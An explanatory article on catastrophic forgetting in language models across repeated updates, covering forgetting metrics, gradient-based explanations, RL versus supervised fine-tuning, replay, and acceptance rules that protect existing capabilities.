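# Catastrophic forgetting across repeated AI model updates, and rules that protect existing capabilities

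## What are catastrophic forgetting, model updates and protected capabilities?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities when a neural network is trained on something new. Researchers using small networks to model human memory described it in the late 1980s, and it still occurs in the language models behind current chatbots and coding assistants. For example, in *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, further on medical material. Its accuracy on medical questions rose, but its accuracy in mathematical reasoning fell drastically, even though learning the medical data didn't require it to get worse at mathematics.

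The problem matters because developers often change working AI systems by adding knowledge, correcting faults, connecting new tools and rewriting instructions. An update is any lasting change to the model or to the prompts, skills, memory and tools around it. The version now in use is the incumbent, and its proposed replacement is the candidate. Most updates have one purpose, but users expect the candidate to still do everything else the incumbent did.

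### How a model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The model's knowledge and how it answers both depend on their values.

The loss measures a model's error as a number that grows as the model's outputs depart from the desired ones. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimize the average loss over a set of examples, usually by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of examples, thousands of times.

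Supervised fine-tuning applies this procedure to an existing model. Developers collect inputs, pair each with the output they want, and use gradient descent to make those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure rates them, for instance by running a program against its tests or by asking people which reply they prefer. Training then makes highly rated attempts more probable and poorly rated ones less so.

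Abro and Tahir point out that the standard fine-tuning objective contains no term for unrelated capabilities. If the loss on medical data goes down, the training run looks like a success even if the model gets worse at mathematics.

### The kinds of update

A model usually goes through several updates before its public release. In pretraining, it first learns to predict vast amounts of general text. Developers may then continue pretraining on text from one field, as the Qwen team did to turn its general Qwen2.5 models into Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, teaches the model to respond to plain requests, so users don't need carefully built prompts. Developers may then use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on long worked solutions to improve the model's reasoning. They can repeat any of these steps after release.

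All of those updates change the weights, but others don't. Many AI agents (systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps, using tools) consult a skill document, a set of written instructions that the agent may also edit. For example, adding an instruction to always run the test suite before answering changes how the agent behaves from then on. These edits can also make a system worse, because a line that helps with one kind of job can interfere with another. But they are easier to undo than weight updates, which spread their changes over millions of numbers, because a developer can delete the harmful line and keep the rest. Strictly speaking, the term "catastrophic forgetting" applies only to updates that train the weights.

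### Where the idea comes from

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the founding experiment, which McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and from 1+2 up to 1+9, until it got them all right. Then they taught it 17 sums involving the number two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. Training on the twos at first disrupted even 2+1 and 1+2, which were in both sets.

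The word "catastrophic" comes from a comparison with people. In Barnes and Underwood's 1959 experiments, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then gradually forgot those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, the old pairs vanished. The cause was learning the lists one after the other rather than a lack of capacity, since the network could learn both lists when they trained it on them together.

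Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a range of networks. In 1999, after a decade of attempted solutions, French reviewed the field and traced the problem to the single set of shared weights that also lets these networks generalize.

French's review cautions that apparent forgetting may not be complete. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often relearned very quickly what it had apparently lost, which suggests that much of the old learning was still in the weights. Later work showed that in some cases more of the learning had been lost. Lower scores in today's models may also overstate forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes coding models that answer a question about a US president and then add a stretch of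 code, which makes the answer hard to grade. A few worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem, so at least some of the knowledge is still there despite the lower score.

Losses in modern models are also rarely as complete as in 1989. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with the versions they came from on 12 public benchmarks (standard test sets). They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge. They had expected much more forgetting, based on research on continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks in sequence. I would not take too much reassurance from this about an untested update, since developers had thought these models good enough to release.

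### Putting numbers on it

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes a way to record results that many researchers now use. A model learns several tasks in order. After each one, the experimenter tests the model on all the tasks and records the accuracies as a new row in a table. In the invented example below, a model receives three updates, each meant to improve one task.

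| Accuracy (%) | Coding | Medical questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 (coding) | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| After update 2 (medical questions) | 84 | 75 | 32 |
| After update 3 (translation) | 66 | 69 | 78 |

Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after update $i$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Backward transfer is the average change in each earlier task between the moment the model finished training on it and the end of the sequence:

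$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)$$

Coding fell from 80 to 66 (−14) and medical questions from 75 to 69 (−6), an average change of −10. The average excludes translation because the model learned it last. A positive average would mean that later training had helped the earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treat a large negative value as catastrophic forgetting.

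Forgetting can be the same quantity with the sign reversed. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it that way, as the score at the end of a task's own training minus the score at the end of the whole sequence, which gives +10 for this table. Chaudhry and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start from the best score the model ever had on the task:

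$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

Coding peaked at 84% after the medical update, so its loss measured from the peak is 18 points. The loss on medical questions is still 6 points, and average forgetting is 12. Measuring from the peak is useful to anyone who maintains a system, because users who had the 84% version will notice the full drop. But test scores vary by chance, and the highest of many scores is probably partly due to luck, so this measure will tend to overstate the loss over a long chain of updates.

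The plain average of each row rises from 50 to 64 to 71. A developer who watched only that average would see steady improvement, even though the model lost more than a fifth of its peak coding score.

A single accuracy figure can hide losses in the same way. Suppose the number of correct answers on the 100-question coding test falls from 84 to 66. The model may have lost 18 correct answers and gained none, or lost 24 and gained 6. Harmon and colleagues argue for counting losses and gains separately because knowledge isn't interchangeable, so knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another. In the second case, forgetting is 24% of the test, and retention, the share of initially correct answers that are still correct, is 60 out of 84, or 71%. Each of the 24 lost answers is a negative flip, an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Harmon and colleagues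 use "backward transfer" for the newly correct answers alone, 6% in this example, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use it for a net change.

Counting items brings in a difficulty of its own, which is guessing. Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. A quarter of the time the first will be right and the second wrong, so the count shows 25% forgetting between two models that know nothing. Harmon and colleagues subtract the losses they would expect from luck:

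$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training and $k$ is the number of options per question. For the coin-tossers this comes to exactly 0.25, and the apparent forgetting disappears. The formula assumes that a model which doesn't know an answer picks evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Real models have favourite letters and favourite wrong answers, so the correction is a rough one.

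### Forgetting, regression and deliberate trade

A regression is any measured decline in performance from one version to the next, whatever its cause. A badly worded skill document, a broken tool or a change in the format of the answers can produce one.

Forgetting is narrower. It occurs when training damages an ability as a side effect, even though nothing in the new task requires the damage. The 1989 addition experiment is a very clear case, since no fact about adding two contradicts any fact about adding one.

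Sometimes, though, the new training rewards the opposite of the old behaviour. For example, a developer might train a hospital assistant to decline questions about drug doses. The hospital's doctors then ask for a version that answers them, so the developer fine-tunes it on dosage questions with full answers, and its refusal score falls sharply. That drop is a deliberate trade, whereas the same drop after fine-tuning on discharge letters would be forgetting. The test results might be identical in the two cases. Telling them apart requires checking whether the training data contains inputs like those in the test, paired with the opposite response.

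Whether a loss is forgetting or a trade determines what a developer can do about it. One common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. It can work when some setting of the weights would serve both tasks. In a trade, replay would put two contradictory answers to the same question into one training set, and no setting of the weights can satisfy both. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's framework allows the same input to require different outputs in different tasks, and a label identifying the task can resolve the conflict. For the hospital, the label might be a reliable sign that the person asking is a doctor. Without such a label, someone has to choose which behaviour the system should have.

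Real cases can be hard to classify. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that the measure of Chaudhry and colleagues can count ordinary confusion between similar classes as forgetting. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and cats may start to mislabel some dogs after it is trained on wolves. Its accuracy on dogs falls, possibly because the task has become harder and not because it has lost anything it learned about dogs.

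### Target and protected capabilities

Developers have to choose which losses matter, because none of these measurements determines that. They can make this choice before training. The target capability is what an update is meant to improve. A protected capability is an ability or safety property that the developer declares in advance must not degrade by more than a stated margin in the update.

Suppose a company wants its assistant to write better code. The target is the share of programming tasks it solves. The company also protects the assistant's refusal rate on harmful requests, which may fall by at most one percentage point, and its accuracy on questions in Hindi, which may fall by at most two. The incumbent model solves 60% of the programming tasks, refuses 97% of the harmful requests and answers 71% of the Hindi questions correctly. The candidate scores 68%, 97% and 66% on the same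 tests. Its average is one point higher, 77 against 76, but the coding gain doesn't help people who ask questions in Hindi. Under an acceptance rule that holds every protected capability to its own margin, the company keeps the incumbent because the candidate's Hindi accuracy is five points lower.

A developer has to list the protected capabilities before seeing an update's test results. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine benchmarks from other areas, for a total of 126 comparisons. They counted a change only if it reached three percentage points, and found 55 improvements, 30 cases of damage and 41 cases with no clear change. With results this mixed, a developer who chose the protected capabilities afterwards could find a list that made almost any candidate update look good.

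The same terms apply to updates that don't change the model's weights, since a drop in capability affects users the same way whatever caused it. If an agent's skill document gains a page of coding advice, coding is the target, and refusals and Hindi can stay on the protected list. The company would run the same tests on the system, first with the old document and then with the new one.

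## Why does training for one capability damage others?

All of a neural network's abilities share one set of weights, so a training step for a new ability can weaken existing ones. How much an existing ability weakens depends on the direction in which the step moves the weights and how sensitive the loss on the old task is to movement in that direction.

### One training step

Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights, and $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the losses on an old task and a new one. The gradient $g$ of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. A training step on the new task changes $\theta$ by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the old loss changes by about

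$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two losses' slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If the losses mostly slope the same way, the inner product is positive and the step lowers both. If they mostly slope in opposite directions, it is negative and the step raises the old loss.

Now suppose that earlier training has brought the old task to its optimum. Every slope of the old loss is then zero, so this term vanishes whatever the new task is. What remains is the effect of curvature:

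$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\; g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\; g_{\text{new}}$$

The Hessian matrix, $H_{\text{old}}$, measures how quickly the slopes of the old loss change as the weights move. At a minimum of the old loss, the curvature can't be negative in any direction, so a small step can only leave the old loss unchanged or raise it. A step along a sharply curved direction can raise it much more than an equally long step along a flat direction, which has almost no effect.

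A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, can illustrate this. The old loss is $\tfrac12(10x^2+0.1y^2)$, the new loss is $\tfrac12((x-1)^2+(y-1)^2)$, and training starts at $(0,0)$, the optimum of the old task. The old loss curves 100 times more sharply in $x$ than in $y$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on the new task moves the weights to $(0.1, 0.1)$ and raises the old loss from 0 to about 0.05, entirely because of curvature. The old slopes are now 1 and 0.01 and the new slopes are both −0.9, so the gradients conflict. The second step raises the old loss by another 0.13, about 0.09 from this conflict and 0.04 from curvature.

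| Weights $(x,y)$ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the old optimum | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), after full training on the new task | 5.05 | 0 |
| (0, 1), moving only $y$ | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| (0.09, 0.91), after training on both losses together | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Full training on the new task raises the loss on the old task to 5.05, and 5.00 of that comes from $x$. Moving only $y$ would have achieved half the improvement on the new task with a hundredth of the damage to the old one. Elastic weight consolidation, an early remedy, uses this difference by penalizing movement in the weights that matter most to the old task.

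The two tasks in this example compete because no setting of $x$ and $y$ brings both losses to zero. Large networks usually have many ways to learn the same thing. We can imitate this by making the new task require only that $x+y=2$, with the loss $\tfrac12(x+y-2)^2$. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ moves both weights equally and again stops at $(1,1)$, where the old loss is 5.05. But $(0.02, 1.98)$ solves the new task equally well, with an old loss of only 0.2. So the damage can depend more on which solution training reaches than on whether the model learns the new task.

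A released language model is probably not at an exact optimum for any single ability, so the gradients for two abilities can have a positive inner product, which means that a small training step for one also improves the other. This may be why Abro and Tahir often saw improvement on material the models had not trained on.

Gradients can conflict even when the old and new facts don't contradict each other. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) traces this conflict to similar internal representations. A question about one person's hometown resembles a question about anyone else's, so the network represents the two with overlapping lists of numbers. A weight change that corrects the answer for one person also shifts the answers for everyone else, in proportion to the overlap.

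### Learning rate, data and capacity

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the learning rate on small models with 6 million weights. They trained the models on English until all had the same loss, then on Spanish until all again had the same loss. Lower learning rates in the Spanish stage caused less forgetting of English, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further. High learning rates in the English stage also reduced forgetting. Earlier work had linked high rates to flatter minima, where the curvature term predicts little damage.

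The learning rate can strongly affect how much a model forgets. In one test in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model retained 97% of its correct answers on other tasks when trained at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, but 33% at $10^{-5}$.

The new data also affect which abilities suffer and how suddenly. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on facts about two groups of invented people. The answers, such as cities and employers, came from a separate pool for each group. The researchers then trained the model only on facts about new people. When the new answers came from both pools, recall of both old groups declined slowly. When the new answers all came from the second pool, recall of the second group barely changed at first, but recall of the first group collapsed before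 the model had learned the new facts. Narrow data can therefore suddenly damage knowledge they don't cover. In a pretrained model, training on four times as many new people made the collapse deeper and longer.

The number of parameters also limits how much a model can learn without forgetting. Earlier studies put the storage capacity of a language model at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal for a fixed training budget, because small models cost less to run. Marek and colleagues cite an optimal range of 7 to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, and up to 60,000 for models built to run cheaply. They compared two 6-million-parameter models, one trained on 20 tokens per parameter and one on 17,000. With a penalty against forgetting, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.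 The heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty was. Among models with equal loss after pretraining, the larger ones forgot less.

That penalty is a form of replay, and it made more difference than model size did. Marek and colleagues add a second term to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

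The replay term measures how far the model's predictions on old text have moved from those of a frozen copy made before the update, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The frozen copy can generate the old text, so it doesn't have to come from the original training data. In the simplest test, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Ordinary training completely degraded its accuracy on the earlier tasks, while training with self-generated replay caused no forgetting.

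They also trained the 1-billion-parameter chatbot Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the frozen chatbot only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing the model for changing its predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and science benchmarks. The penalty worked equally well with another model's public pretraining data. But ordinary training on those public documents caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text.

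These results suggest that learning need not damage old abilities, at least while a model has spare capacity. The evidence comes mostly from models with at most 46 million parameters that learned a single new task. It is still unclear how much spare capacity today's largest models have, because Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from size and loss and did not measure stored information.

### RL's Razor

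In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for one measurement that would predict forgetting under any training method. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some models by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on success or failure, and nothing in the objective penalized departure from the original model. The worked answers for supervised training in mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

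They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Because the learning rate can affect the balance between new learning and retention, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Under reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed nearly flat as the new ones rose, but under supervised fine-tuning the old scores dropped. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks.

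When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry training on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, high accuracy on chemistry still came with substantial losses in other capabilities. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models forget less, but Marek and colleagues compared models that started with equal loss, whereas the larger Qwen models started out more capable.

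Shenfeld and colleagues concluded that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs move on the new task. They measured the distance by KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability the original model gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability after training. The value is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it grows quickly when the new model gives almost no probability to an output that was likely under the original. The researchers averaged this value over inputs from the new task, so they needed no data from old tasks to measure it.

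Researchers studied the cause in an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

Suppose any even label counts as correct for a picture of a 4, and the original network gives each even label a probability of 15% and each odd label 5%. The network could reach 99% accuracy by giving every even label 19.8%, or by giving "0" 98.6% and each of the other even labels 0.1%. The KL divergence from the original is about 0.6 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Supervised training on data that labels every even digit "0" pushes the network towards the second solution. Reinforcement learning rewards any even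 label, so the network can stay close to its original proportions.

A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting among the small networks ($R^2=0.96$), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. One of those measures weighted each movement by the old task's sensitivity to it, much as the curvature term does, but still explained only 58%. This is probably because the curvature formula holds only for small movements, and fine-tuning may have moved the weights much further. Single steps still fitted the derivation, since those with larger KL shifts on the digits tended to point more directly towards higher loss on clothing.

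The fit was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The researchers attribute the unexplained variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Experiments that change one thing at a time give stronger support than these correlations. For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns to give than on the training algorithm.

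The researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from using the model's own attempts or from negative feedback on the bad ones. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, without negative feedback, retained old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used negative examples but took its answers from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own outputs, which AI researchers call on-policy training.

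The mathematical reason is that each round of reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward pulls the model towards the distribution it would have if its wrong answers were removed and the correct ones kept their relative frequencies. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, this one is the closest in KL divergence to what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to the closest perfect solution, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. They also measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in their forgetting law, although both directions predicted forgetting well in the small network (0.93 and 0.96).

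### Replications and exceptions in 2026

Later work has supported the basic comparison. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. The models' ability to follow instructions had barely declined, and there was too little forgetting to be worth repairing.

KL divergence has a more mixed record as a predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests it on two instruction-tuned models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Larger KL divergence correlated with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction following after training on one set of documents, but often with less forgetting of instruction following after training on BioASQ, a biomedical set. Each correlation is based on only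 six trained models, so both results are weak evidence.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a more direct exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities than supervised fine-tuning, even though it produced a larger KL divergence. They also identified the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) that mattered to the model's answers. After two passes through the data, 72.5% of the original set of heads was still in use with reinforcement learning, compared with 59.0% with supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that preserving these internal components may matter more than keeping the outputs close to the original model's.

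However, the experiment doesn't refute the forgetting law. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while the law concerns KL divergence on the new task. They studied only one model, and they applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so they did not compare the two methods from the same starting point.

A model can move away from its starting point even when it learns from its own outputs. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own answers, and a teacher, often a copy of the model with extra information, corrects them word by word. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares this teacher with a model that has the same success rate but keeps the original model's proportions among correct answers and among wrong ones. The teacher is always at least as far from the original model, measured by KL divergence, and any difference in those proportions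 increases the distance. The argument that this causes more forgetting assumes that forgetting increases with KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training partly because the two are given different targets. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. In its analysis, the optimum for supervised training on new data alone contains no old behaviour, and if 10% of the data are old examples, the old behaviour keeps a 10% share. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty barely disturbs the old behaviour, but its target already includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects that such a comparison depends on the targets as well as the training methods.

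The law linking forgetting to KL divergence on the new task is best supported when training contains no old data. Marek and colleagues used replay to hold a model's predictions on old text fixed while it learned something new. With this kind of training, the model's outputs on the new task might change a lot without much forgetting, so a developer who uses replay should not rely on new-task KL divergence as a warning sign.

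### Erased, or only harder to reach?

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model still stores facts it no longer recalls. They used invented biographies to control exactly what the model learned. The model first read biographies of 100,000 people and learned to answer questions about them. It then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

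To find out how much knowledge was left, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model from different stages of the new training, each for a single pass, on questions about half of the original people. They then tested each copy on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so correct answers had to come from what the model had stored earlier. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of the new training. They call this spurious forgetting, because the model had kept most of the knowledge but lost its way of applying it to the task.

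In an experiment by Palit and colleagues, recall of the first group of facts collapsed, then partly recovered as the model went on learning the new facts, without any retraining on old material. Only later did it begin a slow decline. They propose that early training shifts the internal representations of all the old facts together, towards the pool of answers that contains the new ones. This makes the model less likely to give answers from the other pool. The differences between individual facts remain, though a large common shift makes them smaller, because a transformer's normalization layers hold the overall size of a representation fixed. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it.

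The researchers tested this by subtracting the common shift from the model's outputs. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline was real erosion, caused by an accumulation of small changes specific to each fact.

They repeated the work on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, using real facts it had answered correctly. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts fell sharply, recovered and then gradually declined. When the new facts were the makers of real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, because the type of product gives a clue to the maker and the common shift therefore stays useful. Yet removing one dominant direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. So even when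 recall doesn't recover during training, most of the facts that seem lost can still be stored in the model. This evidence comes from a single pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

There is also good evidence of lasting loss. The slow erosion in these experiments did not reverse, and a model near its storage limit has to overwrite something to make room. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The measure subtracts the average representation first, so a shift common to all the paragraphs should have little effect on it. Supervised fine-tuning therefore appears to have moved the paragraphs relative to one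 another, which resembles the kind of change that Palit and colleagues associate with erosion. Rearranged representations can still contain the old information, though, so this does not prove that it was lost.

When a developer finds a regression, a short round of retraining may bring back knowledge that is still stored, but the developer has to teach erased knowledge again from the original material. Brief retraining is also a fairly clean test of whether facts are still stored, because the developer can leave the tested facts out of the retraining examples. The result is harder to interpret for a skill such as arithmetic or careful reasoning, because the retraining examples might teach the skill from scratch. A fairer test would compare how many examples the updated model needs to relearn the skill with how many a similar model that never had the skill needs to learn it.

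## What happens when a system is updated again and again?

Losses too small to notice in one update can add up over a chain of them. Suppose each update preserves a share $r$ of the original correct answers that are still correct, and no lost answer ever comes back. After $n$ updates, the share that survives is

$$R_n = r^n$$

If each of 20 updates preserves 99% of the correct answers that remain from the original system, about 82% of the original correct answers survive ($0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$), and the system now gets nearly a fifth of them wrong.

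| Kept at each update | After 5 updates | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |

An acceptance rule that compares each new version only with the one before it could approve every update in a series even as small losses add up, so a developer also needs a limit on cumulative loss.

Real chains of updates depart from the formula, often by losing fewer answers than it predicts. Some answers are more fragile than others. If a tenth of the answers each have a 10% chance of being lost at every update and the rest are safe, the first update still loses 1% of all answers on average, but about 91% survive all 20 updates because fewer fragile answers remain to be lost each time. Lost answers can also return. If each update loses 1% of the surviving answers but restores a tenth of those already missing, about 92% are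 correct after 20 updates, and the share eventually levels off near 91%.

The loss per update can also grow. In the two-weight example above, the second training step did more than twice the damage of the first. The formula is therefore a baseline for comparison, and only an experiment that follows a whole chain of updates can show how a particular kind of update behaves.

### Twenty facts, one after another

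In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 20 invented facts in sequence. A typical fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradicted ordinary knowledge, and before this training the model answered only 4% of the questions about them correctly. For each fact, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, and merged it into the model before starting on the next fact.

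The experiment compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with the usual belief. The test questions were new to the model in both cases. Some required it to reason with the fact, such as working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, answers that only restated the fact got no credit.

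After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

A further experiment by O'Neill and colleagues suggests that the obvious explanation, that varied examples store a fact more firmly, is not the right one. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, and chose the type of data separately for the original fact and for the later ones. They repeated this for 24 original facts.

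| Strict accuracy on the original fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The data for the later facts made a difference of about 38 percentage points, while the data for the original fact made no clear difference. So a developer can't protect a capability from forgetting just by training it well at first, because whether it lasts depends on every later update. But O'Neill and colleagues did not control how far each update moved the weights, and repeated statements moved them further than varied examples did. Part of the advantage of varied examples may therefore come from smaller changes to the weights.

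Training on the model's own outputs preserved old abilities well in *RL's Razor* but helped less here. O'Neill and colleagues used a copy of the model as a teacher, with the fact in its prompt. The model correctly answered 27% to 31% of the questions about earlier facts when it learned from its own attempts under this teacher, and 13% when it learned from answers the teacher had written. Ordinary supervised training on varied examples did better than either, at 46%.

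The chain of writes also damaged abilities unrelated to the invented facts. The researchers tested the model on 100 items covering school mathematics, general knowledge and formatting instructions. Over 20 writes with varied examples, the less damaging kind of data, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. This is equivalent to losing about 1.3% of the remaining score at each write, close to the rate in the opening example. The 20 writes used only 480 training examples in total.

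Many of the wrong answers came from facts the model had learned later. Across three runs with repeated statements, the model got every question about an earlier fact wrong in 54 cases. It gave 327 wrong answers in these cases, and 225 of them (69%) contained material from a fact later in the sequence. For example, when asked about one invented metal, the model might answer with whatever it had most recently learned about something else.

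The model kept at least some trace of the old facts. Learning a fact raises the probability the model gives to a sentence stating it, and in those 54 cases a median of 69% of that increase remained after the last write. This fits the evidence from Zheng and colleagues that a model can keep knowledge it no longer uses, but it is weaker evidence because O'Neill and colleagues measured only one sentence per fact and did not try to recover the facts by retraining.

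A model that writes its own training data faces the same problem. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, in which a model reads a passage, writes out its implications, called a self-edit, and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that most improve the model's answers about the passage when it can no longer see the text. After training on self-edits for one passage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47.0% of such questions correctly, compared with 32.7% before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

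The researchers then gave the model a stream of passages and, after each self-edit, tested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on them declined gradually as edits accumulated, but did not collapse. When the researchers instead combined the self-edits for 200 passages in a single training run, accuracy over all the passages was 43.8%, not far below the result for one passage.

### Thirty rewrites of a skill document

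Repeated updates can also degrade a system whose weights never change. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite skill documents that human experts had written. In each of 30 rounds, a model received only the current document, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to find problems and improve the text. It saw no tasks, test results or judgments, and its new version replaced the old one.

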